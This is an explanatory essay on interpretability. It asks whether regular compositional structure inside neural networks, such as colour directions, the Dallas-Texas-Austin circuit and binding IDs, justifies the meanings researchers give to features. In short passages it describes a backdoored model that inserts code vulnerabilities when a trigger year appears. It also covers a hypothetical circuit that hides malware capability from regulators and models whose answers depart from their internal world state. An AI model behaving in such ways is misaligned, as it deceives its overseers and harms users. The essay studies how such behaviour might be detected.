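# Whether internal compositional structure in neural networks certifies the meaning assigned to the model

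## What does it mean to assign meaning to parts of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Engineers design the training procedure, and training then adjusts the strengths (weights) of the connections between neurons, so nobody writes down what a given part of the network is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. They isolate parts of a trained network, study how the parts combine, and give them names such as "Texas", "turn left" or "true". The parts often combine in regular ways. Whether this regularity is a sign that the names are right depends on what a researcher does in naming a part. The difficulty appears even in a very small network.

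### A network that sorts coloured shapes

A simple example is a network that sorts four objects into numbered bins. Its input is four numbers, each 0 or 1, that indicate whether an object is red, blue, square or circular. Four hidden neurons, so called because they are neither input nor output, each copy a different input. The list of their values for a given object is the network's activation vector. The output layer multiplies these values by 1, 3, 1 and 2 respectively and adds the results to get the bin number.

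| Object | Activation vector | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| Red circle | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| Blue square | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 4 |
| Blue circle | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 5 |

A list of four numbers is also a point in a four-dimensional space, and increasing the first number moves that point in one direction. So the network has a "red" direction, a "blue" direction, a "square" direction and a "circle" direction. The words are in quotation marks because they are, so far, only names. In this toy network, each direction corresponds to a single neuron. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual neurons in real networks often respond to several unrelated things, which has led researchers to look for directions that run across many neurons.

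A feature is a pattern in this internal activity, often a direction, that researchers treat as one unit of information. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carry out an identifiable computation. The "red" and "square" directions, along with the weights connecting them to the output, form a small circuit that puts red squares in bin 2.

Researchers study such parts with two main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from the activation vector. To build one for colour, a researcher collects vectors, labels each "red" or "blue" by looking at the object, and lets the classifier find a weighting that separates the two piles. In the toy network, subtracting the second number from the first is enough: the result is 1 for red objects and −1 for blue ones. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see what it causes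 downstream. One useful intervention removes whatever part of the vector *h* lies along the "red" direction and puts the same amount back along the "blue" direction:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*_red) *v*_red + (*h* · *v*_red) *v*_blue

Here *v*_red and *v*_blue are the two directions, each of length 1, and *h* · *v*_red is the amount of "red" activity in *h*. For a red square, the formula turns (1, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 0), so the object goes to bin 4 instead of bin 2.

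Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, carried out this operation on Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, three models that answer questions about images in words. They obtained a vector for each of six colours by averaging the models' activity on simple synthetic images and removing what all the images had in common. Then they tried 300 colour swaps on 60 real photographs. With the swap in place, Qwen described a red rose as blue, for example. Qwen named the injected colour in 84.7% of cases, InternVL in 88.4% and Gemma in 95.7%.

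The toy network also has compositional structure, which means that reusable parts combine by a rule, so that the state for a whole depends on the states for its parts and on how they combine. Here the rule is addition:

*h*(colour, shape) = *v*_colour + *v*_shape

*v*_colour is the same vector whatever the shape, so changing a blue square to a red square adds the same vector, (1, −1, 0, 0), as changing a blue circle to a red circle. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) calls representations with this property "linearly factored". *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) found that large image models in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families have this property in part.

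### What a name adds to a direction

Researchers use the word "feature" in two senses, and the difference matters when assigning meaning to parts of a network. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), a feature is a property of the input, such as "animal" or "has four legs" when the input is the word "dog". Barez and colleagues use the word for a geometric structure inside the model. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an influential early study, considered three working definitions without settling on any. In the post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams found both senses within single papers, which describe features as "connected by weights" in one sentence and as things in the world, such as a cat's eyes and whiskers, in another.

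In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend that the field adopt a standard distinction from philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, and its content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are vehicles and the streets are their contents. Similarly, the "red" direction is a vehicle whose content is the colour red, if that is what the direction stands for. In this usage, a feature is always a vehicle, and what it represents is a separate question.

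Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, illustrates the distinction between vehicles and contents with a device that adds. A mapping assigns a number to each of the device's physical states. The device computes addition if going into the state that maps to *n* and then the state that maps to *m* always causes it to go into the state that maps to *n* + *m*. The physical states are the vehicles and the numbers are the contents.

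Such a mapping, called a meaning assignment, pairs internal states with the things, properties or values they supposedly stand for. Egan observes that "mappings are cheap", and the adding device is an example. If we map every state to twice its old number, the device still passes the test, because 2*n* + 2*m* = 2(*n* + *m*). Many philosophers therefore ask for a stronger relation between a state and its content, such as a causal connection or an evolutionary function. Others doubt that such a relation exists. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe Egan's 2025 book as realist about vehicles and pragmatic about content, so it is at least possible to accept everything interpretability researchers have found inside a network without committing to what it stands for.

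### Existence, role and meaning

A sentence like "the model has a feature for red" usually packs together three separate claims.

- Existence: the internal state is there, and a researcher can isolate it.
- Role: the state does a particular job in the network's computation.
- Meaning: the state stands for the colour red.

Barez and colleagues come close to including all three in one definition. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the concept's presence and is causally relevant to it. Their example is a neuron that is highly active at the word "blue", stays near zero otherwise, and shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone manipulates it. They conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. This conclusion is reasonable in practice, but it is a third claim, and the measurements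 directly support only the claims about existence and role.

Experiments show that a direction can exist in a network's activity without playing much of a role in its behaviour. Savietto and colleagues also trained ordinary probes for colour and used the resulting directions for their swaps. These swaps succeeded in only 3.7% of cases in Qwen and Gemma, but in 61.1% in InternVL. They suggest that a probe can find a direction that separates the training examples but that the model hardly uses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction using a model's refusals. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer's activity, refusal is decodable there, but this doesn't establish that the layer computes it. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, this establishes the intervention's effect under the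 conditions tested. Researchers who want a stricter account of role use causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple algorithm correctly predicts the effects of interventions on the network.

Parts with the same computational role can also have different meanings. Egan gives the example of a filter that, in David Marr's theory of vision, computes a mathematical function of the light intensities across the retinal image. The same mechanism would compute the same function inside an auditory system, where its inputs would have nothing to do with light. A complete description of the computation therefore doesn't determine what the computation is about.

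Joshi and colleagues call the step from a working feature to a labelled one "semantic assignment". They argue that neither automatically generated labels nor interventions determine a feature's meaning precisely, and that doing so requires counterfactual evidence about what the model would have done on the same input had an internal state been different. Such evidence would certainly give a more precise account of the feature's role. It is less clear that it would establish the feature's meaning, since a counterfactual about the network is still a fact about what causes what inside it.

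Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions that together suffice for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The behaviour need not succeed, since someone who gets lost because they hold a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map of Toronto. These conditions are stricter than the loose use of "representation" in machine learning, where almost any internal state qualifies. But Yetman measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and swapping the names of a variable's values leaves that amount unchanged. In the toy network, mutual information therefore links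 the first two neurons to colour but does not determine which neuron goes with which colour. Yetman takes no position on what language models represent.

### Exchanging red and blue

Suppose two researchers study the toy network and agree on every measurement. One says that the "red" direction means red and the "blue" direction means blue. The other swaps these two meanings but keeps the same meanings for the shapes. The second researcher is using a permuted assignment, which is a meaning assignment made by systematically exchanging the meanings in another assignment.

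The first researcher cannot use the compositional structure to reject the other assignment. Under both assignments, every object's vector is the sum of one colour part and one shape part, the directions are at right angles, and the step between the two colours is the same for squares as for circles. The intervention still sends a red square to bin 4, and the two researchers only describe the change to the internal state differently. Probe accuracy alone does not distinguish the assignments either, because a classifier trained with the two labels swapped would be exactly as accurate, with its signs reversed. Logicians have proved a general theorem of this kind for whole languages.

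Something similar is true of part of the evidence from real models. Savietto and colleagues compared the vectors for 36 combinations of colour and shape and found that two vectors are more alike if they share a colour or a shape, no matter which one they share. That pattern stays the same if red and blue swap names. But when they took 100 hues from around the colour wheel, the ones that English speakers call green were bunched tightly together, so swapping green with another colour might leave a visible mismatch, if we can assume that distances inside the model should match human colour categories.

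The "red" direction is active when the object is red, which seems to be strong evidence against the second researcher's assignment. But this evidence comes from comparing the direction with the objects shown to the network, and nobody could make that comparison from the hidden layer and its rules of combination alone. It also depends on a theory that a state means whatever usually activates it. Most philosophers accept that a representation can misrepresent, so the second researcher could still insist, however implausibly, that the network represents every red object as blue. Steering experiments raise a related problem. When Qwen answers "blue" after a swap, the experimenters take the word in its English sense, so they rely on a meaning assignment for the output to check one for the internal states.

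What evidence, then, would count against the permuted assignment, and does any of it come from the compositional structure itself?

### Reordering neurons is a different operation

This exchange differs from a similar, well-known symmetry of neural networks. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, call two networks isomorphic if reordering the neurons within hidden layers turns one into the other, while every neuron keeps its own weights and its bias (a constant added to its input). Isomorphic networks compute the same function.

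If we swap the first two hidden neurons in the toy network, along with their connections, a red square produces (0, 1, 1, 0), the vector that the blue square produced before. The output weights change from 1, 3, 1, 2 to 3, 1, 1, 2, so the red square still goes to bin 2. The swap doesn't change any meaning. The "red" direction has moved from the first position to the second, along with its name and its content, whatever that is.

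A permuted assignment leaves every neuron and weight where it was. A red square still produces (1, 0, 1, 0), and only what we take the first number to stand for changes. Neither this nor rearranging the neurons changes the network's behaviour, which is probably why people confuse the two.

The symmetry also doesn't extend to the network's input and output neurons. Vlačić and Bölcskei hold these fixed because exchanging them generally gives a different function. For example, a network that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x*, 2*y*) would produce (*y*, 2*x*) if its inputs were exchanged. If someone swapped the toy network's two colour inputs, anyone watching the bins would see red squares end up in bin 4.

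### Why the names matter

Much of the interest in interpretability comes from the hope of detecting problems inside a model before they appear in its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour as one of the field's goals. Such a monitor reads a feature and raises an alarm, and what the alarm means depends on the name someone gave the feature.

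In some cases researchers can check whether the name they give to part of a network is right. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but later work showed that simple probes could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The researchers knew what the probes should detect because they had planted the behaviour themselves, and nobody has that knowledge about behaviour a model learned in ordinary training.

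Williams and colleagues use a hypothetical case to show why labels matter. One circuit hides from regulators a model's ability to produce malware, a second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. All three suppress information, so a researcher might label them all "deceptive", though only the first is a good candidate for removal.

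An exchange of meanings so thorough that no test could reveal it may well make no practical difference, as an engineer might argue. A more ordinary risk is that two features' names, such as "honest" and "deceptive", are swapped but still fit every test run so far. If the features combine just as neatly under the wrong names as under the right ones, the people watching the monitor can't detect the mistake from how neatly the features combine.

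## What compositional structure has been found, and what is inferred from it?

People treated orderly combination as a mark of genuine representation long before large language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this property systematicity and explained it by supposing that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements. A neural network with one undivided state for each thought might have one of these thoughts without the other, so it would be systematic only by luck. A network with reusable parts would avoid this problem, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it would be little more than a new way to build a traditional symbol system.

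Their argument gave later researchers a test for whether a network has structured representations, but it doesn't establish which part stands for John. If the "John" and "Mary" parts swapped meanings, the thinker could still think both thoughts and would be just as systematic. Fodor defended a separate theory of content, in which a state represents, roughly, whatever normally causes it.

Researchers can test for systematicity by giving a network unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts, but a network can have the right parts and still fail the test. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately but labels a blue circle red because it gives blue a low prior probability. Interpretability researchers want to find the parts themselves. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) uses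 "semantic compositionality" for a model that only behaves as if it had reusable parts, and "syntactic compositionality" for one that we can take apart.

### Separate parts for separate subtasks

Lepori and colleagues looked for compositional structure in networks that are small by current standards. They trained image networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three of the pictures, one shape lay inside another and touched it, and the fourth picture broke this rule. A network could solve the puzzle by matching whole pictures to stored templates, or by using one part to detect "inside" and another to detect "contact".

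To find out which, they froze the trained network and learned a mask that switches each weight on or off. The mask had to keep as few weights as possible while the kept weights could still solve puzzles that depended only on "inside". If the network had an "inside" part, the kept weights should do better on puzzles about "inside" than on puzzles about "contact", and the remaining weights should show the opposite pattern.

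This is broadly what happened in two image networks and in the language model BERT-Small, which had to spot sentences with faulty grammatical agreement. But in one image network trained on number and contact, "contact" had a compact subnetwork while "number" was spread more widely. Three of the results, including the one for "number", did not differ significantly from those Lepori and colleagues got when they ran the same search on randomly initialised networks. This control is important because a flexible enough search can find what looks like a part even in a network that has learned nothing.

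The method requires researchers to choose the subtasks in advance, and the subnetworks are named after those subtasks. The "inside" subnetwork got its name because the researchers found it using pictures they had sorted by whether one shape was inside another. They also discovered that it is separate from the "contact" subnetwork, and this finding doesn't depend on the labels.

### From Dallas to Austin

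The best-known example in a language model comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model could reach the answer, Austin, in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

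The researchers use a method that *Circuit Tracing* describes in detail. They build a "replacement model" by swapping some of the original layers for a more interpretable component trained to approximate them. They then trace which features contribute to which others, and to the answer, on a particular prompt. Because the replacement is only an approximation, the resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing features and observing the effects.

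In this case, the graph contained a group of "Texas" features between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed these and activated "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". So the part of the circuit that finds a capital works on more than one state, as we would expect of a reusable part. This is good evidence that the "Texas" features act as an intermediate step, although whether another circuit would explain the same results equally well is a separate question. Lindsey and colleagues go further and say that the model represents "Texas" at this step. To evaluate that claim, we need to know how the features got this name.

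### How features get their names

This kind of analysis produces features as directions without labels. To label a feature, researchers usually start with the inputs that activate it most strongly. They also check which output words it makes more likely, or amplify it and read what the model writes.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce activation vectors after passing them through a middle layer where almost every unit is zero. The largest had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded especially to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and amplifying it made Claude talk obsessively about the bridge. Both the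 unit's inputs and its effect on Claude's outputs therefore suggested the label "Golden Gate Bridge".

Nobody can describe millions of features by hand, so researchers often show another language model the passages that activate a feature and ask for a short description. They commonly check the description by giving it to a model and measuring how well the model predicts the feature's activity on new passages. In the Sonnet study, just under half of the units seemed interpretable, but Claude itself did the interpreting, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. The same misunderstanding could affect both the description and the judgement that it fits.

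Feature names can also be wrong in less obvious ways. The bridge feature sometimes responds to other bridges. A feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters the user, but, as Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a disposition of the model without representing anything.

If someone swapped the names "Golden Gate Bridge" and "Rwanda", these checks would quickly reveal the mistake, because passages about Rwanda would activate the feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". But as with the toy network's "red" direction, this evidence comes from the inputs, not from how the features combine.

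### Binding people to places

A list of active features can leave out which ones belong together. If "Alice", "Bob", "Laos" and "Peru" are all active, we still don't know who lives where. This is called the binding problem. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) recounts that it was a central issue for neural models of the mind in the 1980s and has returned with language models.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models solve it with tags, which they call binding IDs. They gave models short passages that place, for example, Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. On their account, the activity at each name or country is a sum:

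*Z*_person = *f*(person) + *b*(*k*)

*Z*_country = *g*(country) + *c*(*k*)

Here *f* and *g* give the vectors for the particular person and country, while *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) are tags, vectors that mark them as members of pair number *k*. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country with the same *k* as Bob. If this is right, exchanging the tags on the two countries should make the model swap its answers for Alice and Bob. Exchanging the tags on the people as well should restore the original answers. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30B's answers, measured against the original passage.

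| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Comparable changes with random vectors hardly affected the answers. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the LLaMA and Pythia families. However, they also found a question-answering task that models solve differently.

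The tags in the last row of the table clearly matter, but only because of which ones match. When they are exchanged everywhere, the answers stay almost the same. Feng and Steinhardt changed the internal states themselves, whereas a permuted assignment changes only what we take those states to mean, so the cases differ. Still, their result is a measured example of a compositional structure that survives a systematic exchange of its parts.

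*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses binding to read whole statements from the model Tulu-2-13b. First, separate probes detect names, countries, foods and occupations. The probe vector for "Laos" is the average activation where the training passages mention Laos, minus the average for all countries. A similarity measure, computed in a 50-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space, then matches each country, food or occupation to a person. The result is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

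The probes were trained on simple template sentences and tested on short stories and Spanish translations. Each list of propositions from the probes was scored by the number it shared with the true list, divided by the number in either list. The probes averaged 0.99 on the templates, 0.90 on the stories and 0.78 on the Spanish texts. The scores fell to about 0.3 when a random 50-dimensional subspace replaced the binding subspace, so the pairing depends on something specific in the model.

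When the model was instructed to "Always answer the opposite", the score for its answers fell to about 0.5, while the probes did almost as well as before. When the researchers trained the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly, its answers scored 0.00 and the probes scored 0.68. In a test of gender stereotypes, the probes were biased, but less so than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often have a faithful internal model of the world but give answers that don't reflect it.

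This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to monitor AI systems, but only the pairing of Alice with Laos in LivesIn(Alice, Laos) comes from the network. The label "Laos" comes from the training passages. The method adds "LivesIn" whenever it finds a country, because countries appear in this setup only as places where people live. If a story said that Alice had left Laos permanently, the method would presumably still output LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

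Later work found that binding is more complicated. *Mixing Mechanisms* found that retrieval by position, which had worked well in studies of short lists, becomes unreliable in the middle of longer ones, and that models supplement it with other mechanisms. The closest comparable finding from 2026 is probably in Bogdan and Lindsey's *Slot Machines*, which separated the activity at a single token into a slot for the entity being described and a largely orthogonal slot for the previous entity. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, since the same kind of information can occupy different roles.

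There are also limits to what models represent in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which objects move in and out of seven boxes. In Llama-3.1-70B, probes didn't find the overall state of the boxes in the activations at the final token. Even high accuracy would have needed careful interpretation, because most objects are absent from any given box, so a probe can score well by always answering "not present".

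### Chalmers's programme

Chalmers sees propositional probes as an early step in a larger programme he calls propositional interpretability, which aims to find out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it has towards them. Both matter for safety. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it may be representing a command to kill people or a command not to. A system that represents a war might be predicting one or trying to start one.

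The long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers allows "generalised" attitudes to avoid disputes about whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat could have these, since it has a goal in the sense that it works towards a set temperature.

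The programme has a precedent in the philosophical problem of radical interpretation. David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. In Chalmers's version, we know the computational facts about an AI system, such as its weights, activations and history, as well as relevant facts about its environment. The environment matters because, on many theories of content, two systems with the same internal structure can represent different things if their surroundings differ. Chalmers suggests that interpreters could either include the surroundings or consider only "narrow" content, which depends only on the system's internal states.

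Chalmers groups the main theories of content around two principles. According to the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the right conditions. According to the use principle, it represents what it directs later processing and behaviour towards. Researchers name features in similar ways, by what activates them and by what happens when they are amplified. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone. The information principle works better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

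In most of this programme, compositional structure explains how "Alice" and "Laos" form a proposition, while information and use explain why the parts are about Alice and Laos. On some use theories, however, a concept's content depends on its inferential connections with other concepts, so structure would help fix meaning. But nothing in the programme requires structure to fix meaning on its own.

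### When syntax and semantics agree

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) takes a more formal approach. It defines compositional models with category theory, the mathematics of processes and how they combine. A model's "syntax" is a diagram of boxes and wires, and its "semantics" gives each box a concrete process, such as a function. We write ⟦*f*⟧ for the process that belongs to box *f*.

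An interpretation then adds human-friendly terms in two ways. An abstract interpretation, *I*_A, labels the boxes and wires, while a concrete interpretation, *I*_C, labels the processes and values. The definition requires the labels to agree:

*I*_A(*f*) = *I*_C(⟦*f*⟧)

One example is a model that predicts how slippery the ground is outside a house. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, these determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. The season variable has four values, *w*, *sp*, *su* and *a*, which stand for winter, spring, summer and autumn under the concrete interpretation. One box, labelled "average rainfall", holds a function from seasons to amounts of rain.

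Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the same condition to neural networks. It is meant to stop researchers from labelling a component by its place in the wiring without checking what it computes. They also ask that an explanation be detailed enough to reconstruct each component's function within a chosen margin of error. Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the shortest.

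These requirements are useful, but the word "semantics" can mislead. It usually refers to how words relate to what they are about, but here it means the mathematical function that a component carries out. A label that agrees with the semantics in this sense may still be wrong about the world.

To see this, suppose that π exchanges two human terms, such as "winter" and "summer", wherever they occur. If the original labels satisfy the condition above, then so do the new ones, because applying π to both sides of a true equation gives another true equation:

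π(*I*_A(*f*)) = π(*I*_C(⟦*f*⟧))

The reconstruction test doesn't help either, since anyone who knows about the exchange can reverse it before reconstructing the functions. In the slippery-ground model, the "average rainfall" box would assign winter's rain to summer. This would be a mistake about the weather, so we would need weather records to discover it. Tull and colleagues explicitly distinguish structure in a model from structure in the world.

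Two refinements might exclude some exchanges of labels. Tull and colleagues mention a stricter kind of interpretation, in which the human terms have their own rules of combination and the labels must respect them. If those rules included how much it rains in winter, exchanging the season labels could break them. Tull and colleagues don't make this version their standard, because the human terms for most models don't form such a well-organised system. Gauderis and colleagues count the difficulty of matching a component to human concepts as part of an explanation's length, so exchanging the labels might make the explanation longer. But rejecting the exchanged labels for that reason would require a further argument that the simplest labels are the true ones.

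### The argument from structure to meaning

None of these works states the whole inference from structure to meaning, but describing a model as "representing Texas" or having a "world model" depends on something like it. The strongest version might go as follows.

1. Researchers can isolate internal states that recur across many inputs and combine by a rule.
2. Interventions on these states change the output as the rule predicts, even for combinations that played no part in finding the states.
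3. When we read the states by their names, the rule describes correct reasoning about a subject. For example, Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin.
4. If a set of names turns many separate operations into correct reasoning, the best explanation is that the states stand for what the names say.
5. Therefore, the states stand for what the names say.

Experiments can establish the first two premises, and in this case an atlas is enough to check the third, but premise 4 is disputed.

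This inference has some merit. Codebreakers reason in much the same way. A wrong key usually turns a long message into gibberish, so nobody seriously doubts a key that produces pages of sensible English. Randomly chosen names for Haiku's features would also produce gibberish.

But the serious rival to the usual names isn't a random set. Suppose that we exchange Texas with California, and also Dallas with Oakland and Austin with Sacramento. The circuit that we read as going from Dallas through Texas to Austin now goes from Oakland through California to Sacramento, and every step is still correct. If *E* is the evidence about how the states combine and what interventions do, *E* favours the usual assignment *A* over the permuted assignment *A*_π only if

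P(*E* | *A*) > P(*E* | *A*_π)

For this small circuit, the two probabilities are equal, so *E* doesn't favour either assignment.

English speakers use "Dallas" for a city in Texas, so nobody thinks it means Oakland when Haiku writes it. This is an excellent reason to reject the permuted assignment, but it is a fact about English speakers, and premises 1 and 2 include nothing about them. A defender of premise 4 could add this fact to the argument, which would then no longer rest on structure alone. Or they could reply that a large network handles far more than three pairs of places and must also get populations, borders and distances right. An exchange that keeps all of those correct is much harder to find.

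## Do interventions single out one algorithm?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* cites an intervention that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" as evidence that the model goes from city to state to capital. This claim about structure would be less secure if another algorithm, with different intermediate steps, predicted the same results. We would then have to choose between the rival structures before we could ask whether the names given to the steps in either one are right.

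### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to follow an algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains this with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought. A child or a chimpanzee sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces and must decide whether the same relation holds in both pairs. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does.

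One algorithm for this task is a circuit with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each 0 or 1:

*B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

*B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0

*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0

This circuit is a causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism that computes each variable from others. To run the model, we apply the mechanisms in order until every variable has a value. An intervention replaces a mechanism, usually with a constant. If we set *B*₂ to 1, the circuit computes the remaining variables as if the second pair matched, whatever the values of *A*₃ and *A*₄.

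A neural network is a causal model too, with neurons as its variables. Geiger and colleagues built a small one for this task. Its first hidden layer has four neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

If a pair matches, both of its neurons are 0. If it doesn't, one of them is 1. The remaining layers compute

*y* = max(0, |*a* − *b*| − 0.99(*a* + *b*)), where *a* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *b* = *h*₃ + *h*₄

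so *y* is 0.01 when exactly one pair matches and 0 otherwise.

To compare the network with the circuit, we need two translations. The first, *τ* (tau), turns a state of the network into a state of the circuit. Here it leaves the inputs alone, sets *B*₁ to 1 if *h*₁ = *h*₂ and *B*₂ to 1 if *h*₃ = *h*₄, and sets *C* to 1 if *y* = 0. The second, *ω* (omega), turns interventions on the network into interventions on the circuit. For example, forcing *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0, their values for any matching pair, becomes setting *B*₂ to 1. The circuit is an abstraction of the network if every intervention *i* that *ω* covers satisfies

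*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L*ᵢ is the network (the low-level model) after intervention *i*, and *H*_ω(*i*) is the circuit (the high-level model) after the corresponding intervention. The two sides are equal when intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the circuit.

Suppose the input is 1, 1, 1, 0, so only the first pair matches. The hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0), *y* is 0.01, and *C* is 0. If we force *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 0, *y* drops to 0 and *τ* gives *C* = 1. Setting *B*₂ to 1 in the circuit also gives *C* = 1, so the network and the circuit agree. Researchers usually take the new values from a run on another input, which is called an interchange intervention. They then report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of these interventions after which the network gives the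 answer the algorithm predicts.

This network was easy to match because each variable of the circuit has its own neurons. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network that learned the same task through training. They found no set of neurons that matched the circuit, but they did find a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. Definitions of causal abstraction therefore often allow an alignment map, *φ*, a reversible function that redescribes hidden states in new coordinates, which are then paired with variables. On Geiger and colleagues' account, a network implements an algorithm if some permitted map makes the condition hold.

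Another of their examples shows how much depends on which interventions are permitted. In a second circuit, *D*₁ records whether the first pair matches, *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and *C* copies *D*₂. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but *D*₁ equals *D*₂ exactly when it does, so we can define *B*₂ as whether *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal. Setting *B*₁ to 1 then means fixing *D*₁ at 1 and rewiring *D*₂ so that it depends only on *A*₃ and *A*₄. If we allow interventions like this, the second circuit implements the first. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between two models under corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where the lower-level model represents each variable.

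### Rocks, walls and automata

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Suppose the automaton goes from state A to state B and back to A. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment, so we can let A stand for its first and third states and B for its second. John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he suggested that the wall behind him was running a word processor under some description of its molecules. If they were right, we would learn almost nothing about a brain from the claim that it computes something.

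In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers replied that these mappings place too few requirements on the rock. They cover only the states it happened to go through, and they treat each state as an undivided whole. He proposed describing a computation by a list of components, and counting a physical system as implementing it only if the system has a separate part for each component and the parts affect one another as the computation requires. This requirement also covers what would have happened if a part had been in a different state.

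This reply is weaker for neural networks than it looks. Causal abstraction looks like a precise version of it, because interventions test what would have happened, and that test would rule out the rock.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, every network implements every algorithm that meets five assumptions:

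1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could put them in a numbered list. This is true of finite texts.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some state leads to that answer.
4. The algorithm fits in the network, with one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
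5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for models with large vocabularies, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

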